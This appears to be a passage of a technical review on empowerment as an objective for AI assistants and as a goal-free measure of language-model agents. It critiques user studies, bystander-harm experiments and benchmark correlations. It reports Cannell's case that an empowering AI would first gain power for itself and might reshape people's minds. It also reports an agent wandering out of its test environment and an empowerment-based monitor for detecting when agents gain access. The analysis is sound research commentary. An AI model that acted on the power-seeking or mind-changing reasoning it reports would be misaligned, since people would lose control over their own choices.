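| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 of 18 participants. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Participants also rated Empower's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but that corresponds to 11 of 18 participants, a result that could easily be due to chance.

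Empower's suggestions were accepted at a higher rate, but that doesn't mean it wrote more of the code, since multiplying the averages gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped when its predictions were uncertain. A designer could adopt that stopping rule without any theory of empowerment. The study measured preferences and editing, but not whether participants solved more problems. It also used a much looser threshold than the simulations (η = 4 instead of 0.32), so the two sets of results describe rather different assistants.

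### When other people are affected

An assistant that clears one person's path can block someone else's. Yang and colleagues study this with a user, whom the assistant serves, and a bystander, whom it ignores. If J is the discounted sum of the bystander's empowerment along a run, the bystander disempowerment caused by a trained assistant is

D = J with a reference assistant − J with the trained assistant.

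The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

A theorem states when this happens in terms of trade-off actions, which, compared with the reference assistant, raise the user's present and future empowerment by at least some amount and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be the discounted number of times the trained assistant takes such actions beyond what the reference assistant would do in the same states. If η × δ exceeds every offsetting gain to the bystander, the assistant disempowers the bystander.

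The loss from each action already includes the bystander's whole future, so adding losses over time counts the same harm repeatedly. Suppose a bystander starts in a closet. A random assistant opens the door half of the time, and otherwise the bystander stays inside with 0 bits. A trained assistant always opens the door but then crowds the bystander, who has 1 bit per step in the room instead of the 1.5 bits a random assistant would allow. The bystander is better off with the trained assistant, averaging 1 bit per step instead of 0.75. But at γ = 0.99 each act of crowding counts as a loss of about 49 bits, and the excess losses add up to about 2,400, while the gain from the open door is only about 25. The theorem therefore holds only if the offsetting gains also correct for the double counting. In the appendix they do, because they cover everything the first term leaves out, but the theorem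 then shows little more than that there is a net loss when losses exceed gains.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. For each layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

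| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box without being on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any decrease, however small, so the range from 27% to 96% is less alarming than it looks. An assistant whose side effects were as often good as bad would score about 50%, and five of the eight rates are within 11 points of that. The clear exceptions are the two more capable empowerment assistants, which harmed the bystander less often, and the goal-inferring assistant that could freeze people, which almost always did harm. The two objectives differed significantly only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. Greater abilities therefore made the objective matter more, but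 did not by themselves make an assistant more harmful.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander, since its estimate of the user's future already assumed that the bystander would move at random. The 27% rate may also be low because the reference is a random assistant. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, so an assistant that rarely freezes anyone looks good by comparison.

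The measured quantity also differs from the defined one, which uses a sequence of the person's actual actions. The simulated people follow computed routes to goals that are part of the state, so their actions would contain very little information. The estimator instead tries each possible first action, simulates everyone moving at random for two more steps, and measures how much the first action reveals about the person's final position. This measures how open the person's surroundings are, which is close to classical empowerment over a short horizon.

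The harm took different forms in the layouts where it was greatest. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it. An assistant with no body on the grid left a bystander boxed into a corner because freeing the bystander never helped the user. This case counts as disempowerment only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box.

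The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 other layouts, in which each person needed a key to enter the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Over all 106, the bystander's reward rose significantly and the user's fell significantly.

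This is some evidence for the proxy, because each person's reward moved in the direction one would expect from the weight the assistant gave their empowerment. It leaves open how much each person should count. Yang and colleagues used equal weights but don't claim that these are right. Heitzig and Potham's aversion to inequality would instead give more weight to whoever has less power.

### Should an assistant keep people's options open?

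The practical reason to maximize empowerment instead of inferring a person's goal is that the inference can go badly wrong, as it did when the gridworld assistant buried the goal under a block. Du and colleagues also value the person's autonomy. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can move them aside or carry the person through. Both get the person to the other end, but the person stays in control of the trip only if the robot moves the objects.

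*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (Cannell, 2022) makes the much broader claim that an advanced AI would serve people's values, without a detailed model of them, if it gave people knowledge, health, wealth and influence. Cannell reasons that plans for almost any long-term goal begin by gaining these things. He adds that such an AI would need no special technology, because any highly capable AI will model itself and others, and if it can estimate its own empowerment, it can estimate other people's. Any obstacle to building an AI that empowers people would therefore also hinder building a selfish one.

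He admits that an AI that wants to empower people will first gain power for itself, just as a selfish one would, so its early behaviour won't reveal which kind it is. He proposes testing AIs in simulated worlds and examining their internal workings.

The claim about common plans is stronger than what Turner and colleagues proved. Their result covers most rearrangements of rewards, and only under certain conditions. Even when plans start alike, they eventually have to diverge, since money is useful only if someone spends it.

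Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of where to go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that stops families from having children. Myers and colleagues say this conflict between empowerment and a person's actual goal may be the main risk of their approach. Cannell grants that an AI serving a narrowly defined group of people might seek to end reproduction, but he expects the problem to shrink if the AI serves humanity as a whole.

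Effective empowerment can reward an assistant for undoing a person's decision, though not for simply blocking it, because the person's actions would then have no effect. Suppose a person in a hallway wants to be in one particular room out of eight, and an observer considers all eight equally likely. One assistant lets the person stay there permanently. Another carries the person back to the hallway after every visit, so the person has to choose again. At γ = 0.9, the totals are as follows:

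| | Person settles in the room | Assistant keeps returning the person |
|---|---|---|
| Summed empowerment, given only the current state | 3 bits | 8.3 bits |
| Summed empowerment, given the full history | 3 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Person's reward (at most 1) | 0.90 | 0.47 |

An assistant trained to maximize the values in the first row would keep pulling the person out of the room, almost halving the person's reward. An observer who remembers the history learns nothing from the second choice, so the values in the second row rank the assistants correctly. The theorem uses the full history, but the algorithm is normally given only the current state.

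Du and colleagues saw a similar failure in Lunar Lander. When they gave the empowerment term too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can reach more places from the air than from the ground. A defender of empowerment could attribute this to the short planning horizon. If fuel were limited, hovering would end in a crash, so a copilot that planned far enough ahead would land.

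A short horizon can cause trouble. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant maximized the number of states another agent could reach. With a long horizon, the assistant moved aside to let the agent go through a tunnel to a reward, but with a short one it blocked the tunnel, because the tunnel itself offered few options. A longer horizon helps only when the commitment leads to more options later. Landing a plane does so if the pilot survives to fly again, but a retired couple may be right to give away their savings even though they will never get those options back.

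A commenter on Cannell's post objected that an empowering AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving. He suggested matching the AI's discount rate to people's, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which explains the "almost" in his title. The second suggestion partly gives up the advantage of not having to learn what people want, though perhaps only for nearer and simpler matters.

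The same critic asked how the formula would distinguish giving someone resources from brainwashing them to be better at acquiring resources. Both would give the person more influence over the future. Cannell replied that a superhuman AI could produce wealth more effectively by itself than by changing a person. That may be true, but then whether people's values are protected depends on which method is most effective for the AI. He also expects that people's minds could eventually limit their empowerment and that the AI would then aim to change their minds, which he thinks would probably be in their long-term interest.

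There is much less reason to use empowerment when a person states their goal. In Du and colleagues' gridworld, goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and faster when the list of goals was short and correct. They propose a hybrid that would help with the inferred goal and switch to empowerment when the person gets stuck. It would have moved the block off the buried goal, but it would still need a way to tell whether a person has stopped moving because they are stuck or because they have reached their goal.

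## Measured empowerment and task reward in language-model agents

The assistants in those experiments tried to raise someone else's empowerment, whereas Song and colleagues measure the agent's own. In an ICML 2026 paper, they estimate the effective empowerment of language-model agents and check whether agents with more of it earn more reward across goals. If they do, a developer could rate an agent from records of its behaviour, without writing a program to score every task.

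### Estimating empowerment from text

In a small grid, a researcher can estimate empowerment by counting how often each action leads from one state to another. Counting fails for web pages and chats because their exact text rarely repeats. The estimator, EELMA, starts with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A small trainable network compresses the list for each state and action to 32 numbers. EELMA then uses the same two contrastive losses as the assistants trained by Myers and colleagues and averages the difference between the two scores.

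Each loss gives a lower bound on a quantity of information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. If the second bound is looser than the first, the estimate is too high.

Song and colleagues validated EELMA's estimates against direct counting in two games with text interfaces. In Gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with four boxes. The boxes either trapped the agent, left it a way through, or trapped it but could be moved. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rearranged four disks on three rods, which allow 81 configurations. Across states, the rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and those from direct counting ranged from 0.80 to 0.94.

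In a second test, a language model reworded every observation, so the same state could appear under many descriptions. The table gives mean empowerment in bits.

| | Gridworld | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Direct counting, fixed wording | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| Direct counting, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.025 |

Direct counting fails because each new description looks like a new state, often with only one recorded action. EELMA performs well in Gridworld but underestimates the true value by over 90% in the Tower of Hanoi. Yet Song and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.127 bits across the puzzle's states in this condition. If the average estimate is 0.27 bits too low, the root-mean-square error over the same states, equally weighted, must be at least 0.27. The two figures must therefore describe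 different runs or weightings, or one of them is wrong. This matters for web browsing, where the wording varies much more and nobody can calculate the true value.

Song and colleagues also asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate empowerment directly, and found its scores 10 to 25 times too high. But they asked it for a score from 0 to 10, not a value in bits, and gave it the definition of classical empowerment instead of effective empowerment. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model could estimate effective empowerment.

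### Reasoning and memory in the two games

In their main comparison on the games, Song and colleagues changed one part of the agent at a time and measured empowerment and mean discounted reward. They used a four-by-four grid with six movable boxes and the four-disk puzzle, with random starts and goals.

When the prompt no longer asked the agent to reason step by step, its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and reward fell too. Letting the agent see its last three responses instead of none raised its empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits and improved its performance. Larger Qwen2.5 models had more empowerment than smaller ones, but the Gemma and Llama models showed no clear trend with size.

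These are the paper's most convincing results, because the agent changes while the tasks stay the same. Empowerment and reward plausibly agree here because the Gridworld observations list the positions of the agent and the boxes but not the goal, so the moves of an agent pursuing its goal help predict where it will be later. An agent that keeps walking into the same box has almost no empowerment and earns no reward. However, telling a working agent from a broken one is an easy test, and it doesn't show that empowerment can rank two working agents.

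Making the games harder had a similar effect. With more boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell relative to the channel capacity, and reward fell with it. The Tower of Hanoi never has more than three legal moves, however many disks are used, so the decline there probably reflects the agent's difficulties and not a lack of options.

### Three or four points per website

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B in four domains: the code-hosting site GitLab, the forum Reddit, an online shop (Shopping) and its administration panel (Shopping Admin). They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and mean discounted reward in GitLab, Reddit and Shopping Admin, and no relationship in Shopping.

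The paper tabulates these averages for the three OpenAI models, listed here in the order GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3:

| Domain | Empowerment (bits) | Discounted reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42, 0.51, 0.38 | 0.032, 0.063, 0.035 | 11%, 14%, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42, 0.71, 0.39 | 0.015, 0.054, 0.032 | 5%, 14%, 17% |
| Shopping Admin | 0.36, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.046, 0.069, 0.060 | 9%, 15%, 17% |
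| Shopping | 0.50, 0.69, 0.55 | 0.070, 0.066, 0.059 | 16%, 13%, 15% |

Pearson correlations across these three models are 0.94 in GitLab, 0.86 in Reddit, 0.83 in Shopping Admin and −0.11 in Shopping. The first three cover exactly the reported range, so each plotted point appears to be one model's average, not a task or a run. The paper uses its symbol for rank correlation here, but a rank correlation over four untied ranks cannot fall between 0.8 and 1.

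With so few points, high correlations are common by chance. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, three points give a correlation of 0.83 or stronger, positive or negative, 38% of the time, and one of 0.94 or stronger about 22% of the time. With four points, these chances fall to 17% and 6%. The error bars show how much the estimate varies when EELMA is retrained, so they don't reflect the small number of models or tasks.

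The agreement between empowerment and discounted reward among the three OpenAI models also depends almost entirely on GPT-4o, which ranks first on both measures in every domain except Shopping. Of the other two models, the one with more empowerment earns less discounted reward in GitLab, Reddit and Shopping. The measures rank these two models the same way only in Shopping Admin, where their empowerment differs by 0.006 bits, far less than the variation between training runs.

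The correlation between empowerment and performance also depends on how performance is measured. On Reddit, o3 succeeds more often than GPT-4o but has little more than half of GPT-4o's empowerment. In Shopping Admin, o3 also has the higher success rate and less empowerment. With success rate instead of discounted reward, the correlations are 0.84 in GitLab, 0.19 in Reddit, 0.29 in Shopping Admin and −0.99 in Shopping.

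Discounting makes this difference because o3 is slower. Its successful runs on Reddit take 19.7 steps on average, compared with 13.6 for GPT-4o. The tabulated rewards imply a discount factor of at most about 0.92. At γ = 0.9, a success after 14 steps counts for 0.23 and one after 20 steps for 0.12. Slowness probably lowers measured empowerment too, since extra steps that change little carry little information and lower the average. Empowerment may therefore track an agent's speed better than its ability to finish a task. That may suit someone who pays per step, but most people who ask whether an agent is capable want to know whether it can finish the task.

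Song and colleagues also pooled all 16 combinations of model and domain and found a rank correlation of 0.39 between empowerment and discounted reward. The correlation was lower for simpler measures, at 0.16 for the entropy of visited states, 0.09 for the entropy of actions, and −0.04 for the share of states covered. Empowerment therefore seems to capture something beyond variety. But 0.39 is below the correlation of about 0.5 needed to reach the usual 5% threshold with 16 independent points, and these points aren't independent, because the same models and websites recur.

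The pooled value is lower partly because one bit of empowerment corresponds to different amounts of reward on different websites. GPT-4o has 0.71 bits of empowerment on Reddit and 0.46 in Shopping Admin, but it gets more reward in Shopping Admin.

The measure also requires more task-writing than the term "goal-agnostic" suggests. Song and colleagues had language models invent extra goals to make the agents' behaviour more varied. They used the resulting runs to estimate empowerment but not to calculate reward. A developer would not have to score tasks but would still need goals to give the agent.

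### Control without reward

Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning is the bottleneck in Shopping, which is plausible because the agents have relatively high empowerment there. An agent asked for the price range of a Canon photo printer, for example, can reach the right pages and still compare the prices wrongly. The estimator also cannot detect such mistakes in WebArena. The agent gives its answer in an action that ends the run, so the answer cannot affect any later page. Two agents that made the same clicks but gave different answers would have the same empowerment before they answered.

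A simpler explanation for the missing correlation may be that the models are about equally good at shopping. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 solved 29, 24 and 28 of the 187 Shopping tasks, and these differences are well within chance variation. If chance produced these differences, no measure could correlate reliably with them.

On the copy of Reddit used for testing, the problem was control over irrelevant websites. Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, more than twice the rate of any other model. The real Reddit accounted for 57% of its visits to outside destinations, and Reddit's help site for 18%. Song and colleagues call this jailbreaking but attribute it largely to confusion between the copy and the real site. These visits can raise empowerment because each outside page is another outcome the agent can bring about, but they cannot complete a task on the copy.

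*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explains theoretically why this can happen. It proves two limits on how much an agent's trajectory reveals about its goal. The lower limit rises with the agent's ability to attain its goals, and the upper limit is the information its actions carry about the trajectory. If an agent has eight equally likely goals, each with its own outcome, and attains its goal 90% of the time, its trajectory must reveal at least 2.25 bits about the goal. Its actions must therefore carry at least 2.25 bits about the trajectory.

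High empowerment does not guarantee high reward, because actions can carry any amount of information about things that no goal depends on, such as which outside website the agent visits. This fits the experiments, where almost no empowerment coincided with failure in Gridworld, but high empowerment did not guarantee success on the web. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that their measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

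### Customer service and the agent that does nothing

The third failure occurred in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer according to a company's rules. The scoring program compares the database at the end of the conversation with one annotated goal state (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. In the airline domain, the models with higher empowerment also earned higher reward, but in retail they earned lower reward.

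They attribute the reversal to invalid tool calls. The smaller models made many different mistakes when using the shop's software, and each produced its own error message. An agent that picks at random among four malformed calls, each with a different error message, has 2 bits of empowerment over the next text it sees, while an agent that always makes the one correct call has none. The failure therefore comes from treating the text as the state. If the state were the database instead, the malformed calls would add no empowerment, because none of them changes an order.

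The agreement in the airline domain is also weak evidence. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that only returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Some tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. The Qwen models passed 28% to 34% of airline tasks and 3% to 7% of retail tasks. The empty-response agent has zero effective empowerment because its response never varies, yet it passes more airline tasks than any of the three models. If each model attempted the 50 public airline tasks once, the best and worst differ by only three tasks.

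Across the six combinations of model and domain, the rank correlation was 0.71, but a difference between the domains could produce most of this. If every airline agent scored higher than every retail agent on both measures, and the measures ranked the airline agents in the same order but the retail agents in opposite orders, the correlation would still be 0.77.

The problem with the airline scores can also affect newer models. In tests with a single agent program, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. Two of these scores are below the rate for doing nothing, so a low score here may mean that an agent acted when it should have refused, not that it has little influence.

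### What the login experiment detects

Song and colleagues also ask whether empowerment can identify moments when an agent gains access to something. They modified the Shopping Admin site so that the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in before starting its task. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed to log in on all 182 of its runs, as did GPT-4o without memory on all 20 of its runs.

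Averaged by run, typing a valid username or password scored 0.268 bits, and typing an invalid one scored −0.094 bits. The estimator identified logging in as an important step even though it had no reward or label attached.

True empowerment cannot be negative, even for a single action, because the score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The negative average is therefore an estimation error, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Its magnitude is about a third of the score for valid entries. The gap between the two kinds of entry could still be meaningful if the error affects both equally.

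The individual actions give a more detailed picture:

| Entry | Number of actions | Mean score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid username | 458 | 0.448 |
| Invalid username | 22 | 0.170 |
| Valid password | 244 | 0.210 |
| Invalid password | 265 | −0.152 |

Scores differ statistically significantly between valid and invalid passwords, but not between valid and invalid usernames. Valid usernames have the highest score, even though a username alone doesn't grant access. One explanation is that an agent that types the right username has probably found the password too, so typing the username would predict access without causing it.

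Passwords make up 92% of the invalid entries but only 35% of the valid ones, so part of the overall gap comes from comparing usernames with passwords. Comparing only passwords is fairer, and the gap is still 0.36 bits.

Under this definition, an action can score highly whether it gains or loses the agent access. Suppose half of all password attempts succeed, and each attempt determines whether the agent is inside or outside the panel for the rest of the run. A valid password and an invalid one would then score 1 bit each, because each leads to one of two equally likely futures. If agents can retry after a failure, invalid attempts score less, but still more than zero. A monitor based on this quantity could therefore raise an alarm when an agent loses access as well as when it gains it. Average scores also don't show how many logins a given threshold would miss or how many harmless actions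 it would flag.

### The theorem's assumptions and stronger agents

The two games come closest to the theorem's assumptions. Goals are random cells or configurations, so the prior favours none of them, although it isn't uniform over the simplex. The agent can reach any Tower of Hanoi configuration from any other, but it cannot reach most cells in the version of Gridworld where fixed boxes surround it.

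The other settings fit the theorem's assumptions less well. People wrote the WebArena and τ-bench tasks with particular goals in mind, and an agent that cancels an order may be unable to restore it. Song and colleagues don't test whether their agents are Boltzmann-rational, and the discount factor is at most about 0.92, far from the limit of 1 that the theorem requires. The correlations are therefore empirical findings that neither test the theorem nor draw support from it.

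All the models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and o3 from April 2025. None of the three OpenAI models solved more than 17% of the tasks in any WebArena domain. No other group appears to have repeated the measurements with these models or newer ones.

The relationship between measured empowerment and reward could change as agents improve. *Active Inference* (2026) points out that once an agent chooses its actions by optimizing an objective, the range of actions it might take and its empowerment both shrink. In the login experiment, an agent that always typed the right password on the first try would have no effective empowerment at that point, while one that got it right half the time could have up to 1 bit.
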